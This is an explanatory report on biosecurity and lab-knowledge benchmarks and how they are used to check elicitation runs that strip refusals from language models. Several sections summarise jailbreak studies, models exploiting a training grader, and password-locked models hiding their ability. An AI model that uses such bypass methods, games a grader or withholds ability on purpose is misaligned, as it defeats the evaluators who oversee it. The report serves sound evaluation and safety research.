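CloningScenarios concerns molecular cloning, in which a researcher inserts a piece of DNA into a carrier so that cells will copy it. The scenarios come from real projects and require an understanding of how to plan such an experiment and interpret its results. But each question is multiple choice and covers only a narrow part of the scenario. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the test's successor, calls the multiple-choice format a concession that made grading easier.

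Questions throughout the original LAB-Bench include an option like the last one in the yogurt question, which lets a model say that it lacks the information to answer. Evaluators can therefore report three figures. Suppose a model declines 40 of 100 questions and gets 45 of the other 60 right. Its answer rate is 60%, its accuracy when answering is 75%, and its overall accuracy is the product of the two, 45%. If training led the model to guess at the 40 it had declined, its overall accuracy would probably rise while its accuracy when answering fell. An evaluator who saw only the overall figure might report the change as new knowledge.

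A refusal-trained model could choose this option because it lacks the knowledge or because it is refusing for safety reasons, and an evaluator can't tell which from the letter E alone. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to read the model's explanation, if it gave one, or compare its behaviour with how it handles harmless questions of similar difficulty.

### The virology tests

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is meant to measure tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing the work and rarely write down. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organisation, developed it with the Center for AI Safety. The test's questions describe an experiment, often with an image, and ask what went wrong or what to do next.

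SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the questions were collected. SecureBio recruited virologists, many of them at a scientific conference. Each had at least a year of graduate research experience, and the average was almost six years. Sixty-eight of them contributed more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process. Non-experts then tried to answer the questions using web search, and SecureBio removed the questions they could answer. It also excluded general molecular and cell biology, and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

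This left 322 questions, of which 221 include an image and 101 are text only. Some reports give a total of 279 instead, because SecureBio released a second version in July 2026. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the new version has 172 questions with images and 107 without. That is 49 fewer image questions and six more text-only questions, so at least six of the text-only questions must be new or rewritten. Scores on the two versions are therefore not strictly comparable.

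Many published VCT scores, including Meta's and Reflection AI's, cover just the text-only questions, which make up a little over a third of the current version. These scores don't measure how well a model interprets images of cells or test results, something virologists do constantly.

VCT questions can take open-ended answers, but developers usually use a multiple-response format. The model sees between four and ten statements and must select all the correct ones and none of the others. A harmless question in that format might be:

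A loaf of bread hardly rose. The baker had mixed dried yeast into boiling water, made the dough and left it in a warm room for two hours. Yeast from the same packet had worked well the day before. Which statements are correct?

- A. The hot water probably killed the yeast
- B. The yeast was probably too old
- C. Leaving the dough for another two hours would probably solve the problem
- D. Making a new dough with lukewarm water would test the likely explanation
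- E. Kneading in fresh yeast might rescue the dough

The correct selection is A, D and E. A model that selects only A and D has diagnosed the problem correctly and scores nothing. Reflection AI writes the rule as

Accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[Ŝ_i = S_i]

N is the number of questions, S_i is the set of correct statements for question i, and Ŝ_i is the set the model selected. The bracketed term equals 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise.

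For a human baseline, SecureBio gave expert virologists questions in the areas where each claimed expertise. They averaged 22.1%. This seems very low for specialists in their own areas, and the strict scoring only partly explains it. A few virologists agreed on each answer in the key, and SecureBio concludes that individual experts were worse at reaching that consensus than it had expected. SecureBio suggests that models do well because their training data combines the experience of many specialists.

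Some of the answers in the test's key may be wrong or open to dispute. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers. These hardly matter when a model scores 30%, but they matter a great deal when it scores 90% and the evaluator wants to know what it still gets wrong.

The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, from the same developers, uses the multiple-response format for questions about laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. The July 2026 release has 100 text-only questions that subject-matter experts wrote and validated. SecureBio reports that a score of 31% is above the median for experts answering questions in their own fields.

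Meta classes WMDP and LAB-Bench as public tests and SecureBio's two tests, VCT and the Human Pathogen test, as private. It classes VCT as a test of dual-use skills and the Human Pathogen test as a test of high-risk skills. A private test is less likely to end up in a model's training data, but outsiders need permission to inspect its questions or repeat a developer's result. Keeping the Human Pathogen test private also limits who can learn from its questions.

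SecureBio's companion test, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, has 200 questions on routine laboratory work in the same format, and a score of 33% exceeds the expert median. It is useful because its subject is harmless. If a refusal-trained model did well on it and badly on the Human Pathogen test, the evaluator would have some reason to suspect that the model was withholding knowledge. This result would be far from proof, since the model might simply know less about pathogens.

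### What the format does to a score

Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time on a four-option question. On a multiple-response question with five statements, the model must judge all five correctly. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible selections, so random guessing succeeds about 3% of the time. The rate is about 6% with four statements and 0.1% with ten.

The difference in chance scores affects how an evaluator should interpret a rise in score during elicitation. Suppose a model refuses everything at first, refusals count as wrong, and training teaches it to answer at random. Its score would rise from zero to 25% on WMDP but only to about 3% on five-statement questions. The evaluator would have to subtract the 25-point gain on WMDP because it involved no knowledge.

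A simple formula estimates how much of a score reflects knowledge. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, with a probability g of guessing correctly, its expected score is

s = k + (1 − k)g

which gives k = (s − g) / (1 − g). When WMDP came out, GPT-4 scored 55.3% on its cybersecurity questions. With g at 25%, this corresponds to knowing about 40% of the answers. A model that scores 52% on VCT would know roughly half of them, although its raw score is lower. The formula is only approximate, because real models often rule out some options without being sure of the answer. Someone who can eliminate two of four options has a 50% chance on WMDP, whereas someone who is sure of two statements out of five still has only a one-in-eight chance of getting the rest right.

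The multiple-response format also turns small gaps in knowledge into much lower scores. If a person judges each statement correctly 74% of the time, and the judgements are independent, the chance of getting all five right is 0.74⁵, or about 22%, which is close to the expert average on VCT. Experts who are right about three statements in four could therefore score below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test.

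Meta's private test of laboratory knowledge gives a rough idea of how much the answer format affects scores. It has 200 questions with one correct answer and 100 with several, all drawn from the same set of laboratory procedures. The four models scored between 69.5% and 76.5% on the single-answer questions, but between 28.7% and 42.2% on the multiple-response ones. Part of the drop may be due to harder questions, since the two sets are different. The models' scores also covered a wider range on the multiple-response questions, 13.5 points compared with 7, although those scores are less certain because there were fewer questions.

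A program can score all of these formats, but it first has to find the answer in the model's response. Reflection AI asked models to end with a line giving their chosen letters, and some copied a dollar sign from the template. The program treated their answers as missing until the team removed the sign. Two of Meta's models sometimes formatted their answers incorrectly, so Meta used a language model to extract the choices. Without such fixes, a model that had only learned to follow the template during training would appear to have gained knowledge.

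Refusals can cause a similar confusion. Reflection AI did not count them separately on VCT or the Human Pathogen test, so a refusal affects the score in the same way as a wrong answer. It did count them on World-Class Biology, where its model Beam refused 4.9% of the time. Leaving out the refusals raised Beam's accuracy from 37.9% to 39.8%. The effect would be much larger for a model that refused often. World-Class Biology is unsuitable for checking a model grader because a panel of three language models grades the answers, though they follow an expert rubric.

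### Where scores stand in 2026

The most recent results come from Meta's report of May 2026 and a later report from Reflection AI. Both cover only open models, and the four in Meta's comparison were no longer new when the report came out. The table includes launch scores for comparison.

| Test | Expert reference | Launch score | Scores reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | none given | 82.2% (GPT-4) | 78.1–86.4% |
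| WMDP, chemistry | none given | 64.7% (GPT-4) | 64.6–76.5% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | none given | 55.3% (GPT-4) | 61.4–70.5% |
| VCT, first version | 22.1% | 43.8% (o3) | 23.8–40.7%, text only |
| VCT, second version, text only | 21.1% | – | up to 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen test | 31% | – | 48.3–61% (Reflection AI); 31.2–48.1% (Meta) |

Scores on WMDP's biology questions are close to their ceiling, so elicitation can reveal little more. GPT-4 already scored 82.2% in 2024, and the best model in Meta's comparison scored 86.4%. The chemistry and cybersecurity questions leave more room for scores to rise.

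Laurent and colleagues say that models have also come close to saturating some LAB-Bench families, and that scores on CloningScenarios have passed the human level, though they repeat the original paper's caution about how it measured human performance there. But the four models Meta tested remained below the expert baselines on ProtocolQA and SeqQA.

The virology tests leave more room for scores to rise, but models have already passed the human baseline. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first to beat the median expert on VCT. When SecureBio published its results, OpenAI's o3 had the highest score and did better than 94% of the virologists on questions matched to their expertise. On the second version's text-only questions, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%, compared with 21.1% for experts. Comparing a new model with experts is therefore no longer very informative.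 For an elicitation run, it is more useful to compare the model with itself before training or with a version that does not refuse.

Some rankings mean little, as on the Human Pathogen test, where Beam came first of 13 models with 61% but the next four scored 60% or more. The test has 100 questions, so one point is a single question. Meta's 95% confidence intervals for it were about 8 to 9 points either side of the score, compared with about 2 points for the biology section of WMDP, which has more than twelve times as many questions. Noise on the Human Pathogen test could easily hide a small gain from elicitation.

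Beam refused or deflected 88.9% of harmful requests in Reflection AI's own safety tests, yet it had the highest score on a test about dangerous pathogens. It must have answered at least 61% of the questions to earn that score. Even questions that Meta classes as high-risk do not reliably trigger refusals, perhaps because they look like ordinary troubleshooting.

### Which test is closest to laboratory practice?

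VCT comes closest to practice, at least with its images. Working virologists based the questions on problems they had met, and reviewers removed questions that a search could answer. SecureBio asked some participants whether a model with comparable ability would make them more productive, and almost all expected a large gain. This suggests that they found the questions realistic, although none of them was using a language model at the time. The text-only version is further from practice because someone has already described what the scientist saw.

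The Human Pathogen test covers the same kind of practical knowledge and is more relevant to weapons, but it has no images.

ProtocolQA comes next because finding a fault in a procedure is a real laboratory task, but its faults are artificial and the answer options show the model where to look. CloningScenarios is based on real projects, but its questions are more about planning and interpretation than about handling a failed experiment. SeqQA is further away still, because researchers do its everyday molecular biology tasks at a computer.

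Of these tests, WMDP is the furthest from practical work. Li and colleagues say that some of its biology questions involve tacit knowledge, including troubleshooting, but acknowledge that a model may do well by remembering facts from published papers. However, WMDP has by far the most questions, so it is the best of these tests at detecting a small change in what a model knows.

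## How is a benchmark used to check an elicitation run?

The basic check is to give the model the same benchmark before, during and after training and compare the benchmark results with the grader's scores. The benchmark isn't part of the reward. If the model has learned a phrase that raises the grader's scores, that phrase won't help it answer multiple-choice questions correctly.

### Setting up the check

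The benchmark should cover the same domain as the training, since a chemistry test would reveal little about a run on virology. It should also be held out, meaning none of its questions appeared in the training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Their biology training data included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions and LAB-Bench's CloningScenarios, so those tests could not be used to check that run.

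A test also becomes less reliable as a check if the evaluator uses it to decide when to stop training. A peak in the score is partly due to chance, so an evaluator who stops there will overstate the model's ability. In their cybersecurity work, Wallace and colleagues used Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, to decide when to stop, and kept a separate set of professional-level challenges for the final test. Because the model could browse the web, they also blocked sites that published solutions.

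The evaluator should then change only the model and keep the rest of the test fixed, including the prompts, the tools and the limit on answer length. When Meta tried six system prompts, which are standing instructions that come before each question, on its coding model, scores ranged from 28.9% to 34.0% on the Human Pathogen test and from 48.6% to 53.1% on ProtocolQA. Some of that spread is probably noise, but an evaluator who used the default prompt before training and searched for the best prompt afterwards could report a gain of four or five points that training did not cause.

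A model accessed through a company's servers may also change between tests. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how models handle risky and harmless biology requests, reran four commercial models in July 2026 with the same prompts and grading to check whether their behaviour had changed.

Testing the model on the benchmark during the run shows when its reward and benchmark score diverge. In *When the Judge Gets Played*, the formatting trick became dominant around step 400. Testing only the first and last versions of that model could have revealed the problem, but not whether an earlier version was worth keeping.

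The evaluator also needs a reference model, a version of the same model without refusals, to estimate what the model could score if it tried every question. Wallace and colleagues made one by using reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and they report that this approach can preserve scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. But this is much the same kind of training that the evaluator is trying to check. A version from before the developer added refusals would be better, but outsiders seldom have access to one.

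For each question, the evaluator records whether the model refused, gave an answer the scoring program couldn't read, answered incorrectly, or answered correctly. Unreadable answers need a separate count so that an improvement in formatting isn't mistaken for an improvement in knowledge. The evaluator should also decide before the run what counts as a refusal. Reflection AI, for example, counts a BioTIER response as a refusal if the provider's safety system blocks it or if it comes back empty.

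### Accuracy lost

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, devised a measure that combines these figures. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model past its refusals, and they wanted to know how much accuracy a model loses when it answers under one. They took harmless questions with known answers, including 1,000 from WMDP's biology section, and made models refuse them. They then compared the jailbroken models' answers with those of the original models. Their measure, which they call the jailbreak tax, is

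accuracy lost = (reference accuracy − accuracy when answering) / reference accuracy

The loss varied widely between jailbreaks. The formula also applies to reinforcement learning with a grader and to any other method that gets a refusal-trained model to answer. The formula uses accuracy on the questions the model answers because overall accuracy wouldn't distinguish a method that leaves the model refusing from one that makes its answers worse.

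Here is an invented example with a benchmark of 1,000 questions.

| | Questions answered | Correct answers | Accuracy when answering | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1,000 | 700 | 70% | 70% |
| Model before training | 400 | 280 | 70% | 28% |
| Model after training | 980 | 588 | 60% | 58.8% |

Overall accuracy has more than doubled, and a grader that approved most answers would show a similar rise. But accuracy on the questions the model answered has fallen from 70% to 60%, a relative loss of 14.3%. If the model had answered 98% of the questions at its original accuracy, it would have scored 68.6% overall. Answering more questions therefore added 40.6 percentage points to overall accuracy, and the less accurate answers reduced it by 9.8.

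On four-option questions, the formula understates the damage. In this example, it would give a loss of 64% instead of 100% for a model that only guessed. With the earlier correction for guessing, the estimated share of answers known is 60% for the reference model and about 47% for the trained model, so the loss is 22%.

The result can also be negative, which means the trained model scored higher than the reference model. Either the training added knowledge or the reference model scored below its full ability.

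### Comparing the same questions

The accuracies of 70% and 60% are not quite comparable, because the model answered 400 questions before training and 980 afterwards. Before training, it may have answered the easier questions and refused the harder ones. This is plausible for a refusal-trained model, since a question about basic biology is likely to be both easier and less likely to be refused than one about laboratory work with a pathogen. Accuracy would then fall as the model began to answer the harder questions, even if it knew as much as before.

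The remedy is to check how the trained model does on the original 400 questions. Two quite different runs could produce the totals in the example, assuming the model still answers all 400 after training.

| | Before, original 400 | After, original 400 | After, 580 new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers got worse | 280 correct (70%) | 240 correct (60%) | 348 correct (60%) |
| The new questions are harder | 280 correct (70%) | 280 correct (70%) | 308 correct (53%) |

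If the answers got worse, the training has made the model miss 40 questions that it used to answer correctly. If the new questions are harder, the training hasn't reduced the model's accuracy on the questions it was already answering.

The reference model should also be scored on the same questions. Suppose it still gets 70% overall, with 85% on the original 400 questions and 60% on the other 600. The untrained model got 70% on the original 400, so it was already 15 points below the reference model. Its loss appeared to be zero because its accuracy on the 400 easier questions was compared with the reference model's accuracy on all 1,000.

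A model's score can stay constant while its answers to individual questions change. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four models on 433 engineering questions in two languages. Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the languages, but each model answered between 13.6% and 19.6% of the questions correctly in only one language. An evaluator should therefore count how many answers went from right to wrong during a run and how many went from wrong to right. If a model answers 280 questions correctly before the run and 280 after it, but only 200 of those questions are the same, the training has probably done more than make the model willing to answer.

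### How large a change is needed?

Scores also vary by chance. If a model answers n questions and gets a share p of them right, the usual 95% confidence interval, as given by Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 60% of 980 answers are correct, the 95% confidence interval is about 3 percentage points either way. If a model gets half of the Virology Capabilities Test's 107 text-only questions right, the interval is about 9.5 points either way.

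On 107 questions, the margin of error for the difference between a 70% score and a 60% score is almost 13 points if the evaluator treats the scores as independent, so a ten-point fall could easily be chance. Comparing the scores question by question makes the test more sensitive because it removes the variation that comes from some questions being hard for both versions of the model. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, the margin shrinks to about 9 points, just small enough to detect the fall. The correlation between two versions of one model may well be higher.

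Asking each question several times reduces the variance of a model's score, but only up to a point. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly across questions, asking twice cuts the variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions. Meta asked each model the 100 Human Pathogen test questions seven times. Treating the 700 answers as if they came from separate questions would give a margin of error of less than 4 points. Meta's method accounts for there being only 100 questions, and its margins were about twice as wide.

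Questions that share a source are not fully independent. Accounting for this dependence tripled the standard error on one reading test that Miller examined. The same may apply to WMDP, since many of its biology questions came from published papers. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues note in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that the consortium that wrote these questions did not say which paper each one came from. An outside evaluator therefore cannot make the correction.

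Testing more versions of a model makes a false alarm more likely. Ten versions give 45 pairs to compare, and at the usual 5% threshold about two would differ significantly by chance even if the training had no effect. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) addresses this by analysing all the models' scores in a single statistical model. Choosing the decisive comparison before the run, such as the first version against the last, is simpler and often good enough.

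Evaluators need to be just as careful about calling a score flat. A test with 107 questions can't detect moderate changes, so many runs will look flat. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds on a method by Kaplan that fixes in advance how small a change must be to count as no change. If the limit is 3 points, the evaluator can call a score flat only when the whole confidence interval for the change lies between −3 and +3. Kaplan's method also compares two samples from the same model to measure how much scores vary when the model hasn't changed. It includes changes known to be real to confirm that the test can detect them.

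### Reading the reward and the benchmark together

Once the evaluator knows which changes are larger than noise, there are four combinations to interpret. Here, the benchmark score means overall accuracy.

| Grader's score | Benchmark score | Possible explanations | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | More willingness to answer, knowledge that the model had not displayed, or new learning | Answer rate, and accuracy on the same questions |
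| Rises | Flat | Knowledge that the benchmark already showed, or grader exploitation | The benchmark score compared with the reference model's |
| Flat | Rises | A grader that misses or penalises correct answers, or better handling of the test's format | A sample of graded answers, and the count of unreadable ones |
| Flat | Flat | No knowledge, no attempts to reinforce, or no room to improve | Answer rate in training, and the reference model's score |

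When both scores rise, the evaluator still has to separate willingness to answer from knowledge. If a higher answer rate accounts for the whole gain on the benchmark, the model has become more willing to answer, and its accuracy when answering shows how much it knows. If accuracy also rises on questions the model was already answering, the evaluator compares its score with the reference model's. Elicitation would produce a rise that stops near the reference model's score, and a rise well beyond that looks more like learning.

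When a model exploits the grader, we expect the reward to rise while the benchmark score stays flat, but a successful run can look the same. The level of the benchmark score helps to tell them apart. If it stays at 30% on four-option questions, barely above guessing, while the grader's average climbs to 0.9, the model is probably writing convincing answers about a subject it does not know. If the benchmark stays at 70% and the reference model also scores 70%, the model has the knowledge, but these figures alone can't show whether its written answers use it.

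The opposite pattern, a flat reward with a rising benchmark score, suggests a problem with the grader. It may mark correct answers down for being harmful, or its scores may have started too high to rise much.

When both scores are flat and the reference model also did badly, it is reasonable to conclude that the model lacks the capability being elicited. If the reference model did well, the training has probably failed, perhaps because the model refused so consistently that it never produced an attempt to reward.

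The benchmark score can also fall while the reward rises. Accuracy on the questions the model does answer then shows whether its answers have got worse or it only answers less often. If the answers have got worse, a test on an unrelated subject shows whether the damage is general. Nikolić and colleagues used this kind of test to check their preparation, in which they taught models to refuse biology questions. They found no significant change in the models' accuracy on mathematics problems.

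### When the model already answers the benchmark

In the worked example, the model refused 60% of the benchmark questions at the start. Refusal-trained models rarely refuse that often on real hazardous-knowledge benchmarks. None of the four models in Meta's comparison refused any questions on ProtocolQA, SeqQA, the Virology Capabilities Test or the Human Pathogen test.

One of those models was gpt-oss-120b, which does refuse when a request is openly dangerous. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI's released models scored about zero on long-form questions about creating biological threats because they always refused. Most of the other biology tests in that study used benign proxy questions and drew few refusals. Likewise, Nikolić and colleagues had to make their models refuse WMDP's questions, because models with ordinary refusal training treat them like harmless questions.

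The evaluator should therefore measure the answer rate on requests like those used in training as well as on the benchmark. BioTIER contains 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Reflection AI's model Beam scored 64.6% on the high-risk requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models with prompts about drug targets in the human body and proteins linked to pathogens. Both benchmarks measure refusal but don't measure whether the answers are correct.

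Suppose a model answers 99% of the proxy questions before training and gets 70% of them right, and neither figure changes during the run. Meanwhile, its answer rate on the training questions rises from 2% to 95%, and the grader's average score rises from 0.01 to 0.75. The benchmark shows that the model already knew a good deal about the field and could show it on multiple-choice questions without elicitation. But it gives little evidence of whether the new free-text answers contain that knowledge. The model might choose the right letter 70% of the time and still write long answers that omit the crucial fact or get it wrong, and the grader might accept them.

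The main weakness of this check for real refusal-trained models is that the benchmark measures knowledge the model already showed before the training, while the training changes what it writes in response to other questions.

### Asking for the same fact in two ways

An item-matched design makes the connection by asking for the same fact twice, once as a fixed-answer question and once in free text. In a free-text version of the earlier yogurt question, for example, the model has to write its own answer about what the cook should change. Both forms have the same correct answer, so a grader only has to check whether the response says to let the milk cool before adding the yogurt.

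Multiple-choice and free-text questions test different abilities. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that multiple-choice questions mainly test the ability to rank the options or recognise a correct one, and favours comparing free-text answers with a reference answer. The comparison still requires some judgment by a model or a person, but much less than grading without a reference answer.

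The gap between multiple-choice and free-text accuracy can be large, even on harmless subjects. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared 850 pairs of multiple-choice and free-text results on news questions. Three graders scored the free-text answers, and the comparison used whichever grader gave the highest accuracy. Multiple-choice accuracy was still about 11 points higher for the strongest model and 21 points higher for the weakest. A gap that differs this much between models could also change during training, so an evaluator can't safely estimate free-text accuracy by subtracting a fixed amount from a multiple-choice score.

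*LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of how well models understand long recordings, compared five commercial models' multiple-choice and free-text answers to the same questions. When the models chose the right option, their free-text answers averaged only 53.8 on a rubric, compared with 34.1 when they chose the wrong one. A correct choice was therefore weak evidence that a model would write a good answer. Models also sometimes wrote a good answer but chose the wrong option, about a third as often as they did the opposite. On one question, all five models gave the right answer in free text, but four chose a more dramatic wrong option when they saw the list.

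O'Brien and colleagues similarly took the 1,076 WMDP biology questions that make sense without their options and showed models only the question. Instead of having the models write answers, they calculated the probability each model assigned to each of the four options, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable as its choice. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.4% on the full biology section in the ordinary format and 46.3% on this version. Tulu-3 8B scored 69.6% and 49.8%, which is lower than Llama in the ordinary format but higher without the options. Part of the drop may come from losing clues in the options, and part from the change in the set of questions. The drop still suggests that a model's WMDP score overstates how readily it would produce the same facts unprompted.

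In an elicitation run, the evaluator would test every matched question in both multiple-choice and free-text form, before and after training. The two forms should go in separate conversations, since the list of options would otherwise give away the free-text answer.

Suppose there are 200 matched questions on a subject that the model refuses to discuss in free text. Before training, the model gets 140 right in the fixed form and refuses all the free-text versions. After training, it gets the same 140 right in the fixed form, writes 190 free-text answers, and gets 100 of those right. It also got 92 of those 100 questions right in the fixed form. The grader used in training, which has no answer key, approves 170 of the 190 free-text answers.

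The fixed-form score is flat, as in the earlier example, but now the evaluator can learn something from it. The 92 answers are good evidence of elicitation, because the model could already recognise those facts and has begun to state them. It can pick another 48 facts from a list but did not state them correctly. The other 8 correct answers might reflect new learning, or the options might have misled the model in the fixed form. Since only 100 answers were right, the grader approved at least 70 wrong ones.

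Matched questions are hard to write for dangerous subjects. The free-text version has to be alarming enough for the model to refuse it, but the answer has to be safe for the evaluator to store. The answer also has to be short and undisputed, whereas the requests that most worry evaluators often call for a long plan with many acceptable versions. Evaluators can avoid the safety problem by teaching a model to refuse a harmless subject, as Nikolić and colleagues did, and then measuring how much of its knowledge a method recovers. They can then ask anything and check every answer, but the refusals are artificial and may be easier to remove than those a developer trained.

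## What have experiments with known correct answers shown?

To measure how much of a model's ability an elicitation method recovers, researchers need a model whose ability they have already measured. They have made such models in two main ways. In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password (*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*). In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse harmless questions in order to measure the jailbreak tax.

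### Refusing school arithmetic

Besides the WMDP biology questions, Nikolić and colleagues used 1,000 school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K set and competition problems from MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. They tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. To make these models refuse, they either gave them a standing instruction not to answer questions on the topic or fine-tuned them on examples of refusals.

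| Model | Original accuracy, WMDP biology | Original accuracy, GSM8K | GSM8K refusals after instruction | GSM8K refusals after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5% | 82.1% | 69.5% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.2% | 93.9% | 99.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 82.8% | 95.1% | 78.3% | not tried |

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on the refusals that Anthropic had trained into it. They used a language model to reword arithmetic problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking without changing the sums, and Claude refused 92.8% of them. Odd wording alone could make a problem harder, so they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept a problem only if Claude solved the fantasy version.

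They then tried eight ways of bypassing the refusals. They counted a bypass as successful only if the answer came in the required format, and they measured accuracy only on successful attempts, using the accuracy-lost formula given earlier.

Some elicitation methods cause little or no loss of accuracy. When the researchers told Llama 70B to ignore the instruction to refuse, it answered as accurately on both WMDP and GSM8K as it had before that instruction was given. This is a useful control because it means the instruction had not damaged the model's knowledge, so any loss under another method must come from that method. Fine-tuning the model on correct answers also lowered accuracy only slightly.

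At the other extreme, a method in which a second language model rewrote the request reduced Llama 70B's accuracy on school arithmetic by about 91% (the paper's abstract gives the largest loss as 92%). That would take the model from 93.9% to about 8%. On WMDP, this method and fine-tuning each got answers about equally often, but they reduced accuracy by very different amounts.

Percentage losses on WMDP and on arithmetic aren't directly comparable, because guessing produces more correct answers on WMDP's multiple-choice questions. If Llama 70B lost all the relevant knowledge, its score would fall by about 68% on WMDP but nearly 100% on arithmetic.

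Rewriting may have changed some of the questions, though in some versions Nikolić and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the second model to alter only the text around the question. But many of the errors were ordinary mistakes in reasoning. In one problem, a worker earns 20 kilograms of cargo more than a colleague after 20 shipments. The model solved the harmless version correctly. After a bypass, it explained its working on the harmful version in detail but misapplied the pay rises and got the wrong answer, 7. A grader with no answer key could easily accept such an answer.

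The researchers also looked for something that would predict the loss:

- **Bypass success.** They found no clear relationship. One method that largely preserved accuracy got answers to fewer than 20% of the WMDP questions, while others got many answers and ruined them. The exception was Llama 405B on WMDP, where the more successful methods tended to cost slightly more.
- **Model size.** For most methods, losses were about as high on the 405-billion-parameter model as on the smaller ones.
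- **Difficulty.** On the hardest MATH problems, the rewriting method cost Llama 70B more than 80% of its accuracy and two others cost it more than 40%. But the rewriting method did even more damage on school arithmetic.

The Claude result is the most relevant to refusal-trained models because the refusals were real. Two of the methods got Claude to answer over 99% of the problems, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%. An evaluator who counted only refusals would have reported that both methods succeeded almost completely.

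### Did other researchers find the same loss?

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) had already suggested that bypassing refusals makes answers worse. It compared automatic graders with human ratings of 1,361 responses to forbidden requests and found that most earlier graders overrated the responses. The worst grader counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success, and its scores were 0.48 too high on average on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers suspected that the graders were giving credit for willingness even when the response was not useful.

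To measure ability separately from refusal, the researchers applied 37 bypass methods to harmless questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-4o had no reason to refuse these questions, so a lower score had to mean worse answers. The methods that were best at overcoming refusals in other tests tended to lower GPT-4o's score the most. The test had only 171 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points on a score of 80%, so the overall trend is more reliable than the result for any one method.

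The study found a similar trend when it gave forbidden requests to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. This evidence is weaker because a model graded the answers. The rubric averages how specific and how convincing an answer is, and a wrong answer can be both.

Nikolić and colleagues found no such link between success and loss, but they compared only eight methods, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

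Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), in *AgentHarm*, reached a more worrying conclusion about how much ability a model keeps when its safeguards are bypassed. They gave models harmful tasks that required several steps with simulated tools, such as searching for a supplier and then sending an email, and wrote a harmless counterpart for each. They scored the results mostly with hand-written checks and used a model to judge only narrow points.

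Under one bypass method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate fell from 85.2% to 16.7%. It scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it attempted, almost the same as its 82% on the harmless versions. GPT-4o scored modestly lower on the harmful tasks, at 84.2% against 89.9%.

This contradicts the general claim that bypassing refusals makes a model less able, but it is compatible with Nikolić and colleagues' results, in which some methods also reduced ability very little. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the loss for only one method, and they describe their tasks as relatively easy. A small loss may not show on easy tasks because the model can still complete them.

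### Newer models

The finding about model size did not hold for newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models under 28 bypass methods on WMDP, the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, two LAB-Bench families and the GPQA Diamond science questions. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to reason for as long as it could, lost 7.7%.

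| Test | Haiku 4.5, plain question | Haiku 4.5, average under bypass | Opus 4.6, plain question | Opus 4.6, average under bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |

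Most of the remaining loss for Opus comes from CloningScenarios, where it lost about a quarter of its accuracy. Its average loss on the other four tests was about 3.5%. The CloningScenarios figure is the least certain, because the reported scores are consistent with a test of only 33 questions, each worth about 3 percentage points.

The choice of methods probably explains much of why size mattered here and not in the earlier study. Nineteen of the 28 methods disguised the text of the question, and the smaller models often couldn't work out what it said. A model that can't read a question will get it wrong even if it knows the answer. With the other methods, the loss dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and the next model up and mostly stayed below 10% after that. Nikolić and colleagues also compared three sizes of a single model generation, whereas Zhu and colleagues compared models that differed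 in much more than size.

The two studies also measured the loss differently. Nikolić and colleagues left out refusals and unreadable answers. Zhu and colleagues counted them as wrong by dividing correct answers by all the questions on the test. Their 2026 losses may therefore reflect some unwillingness to answer as well as worse answers.

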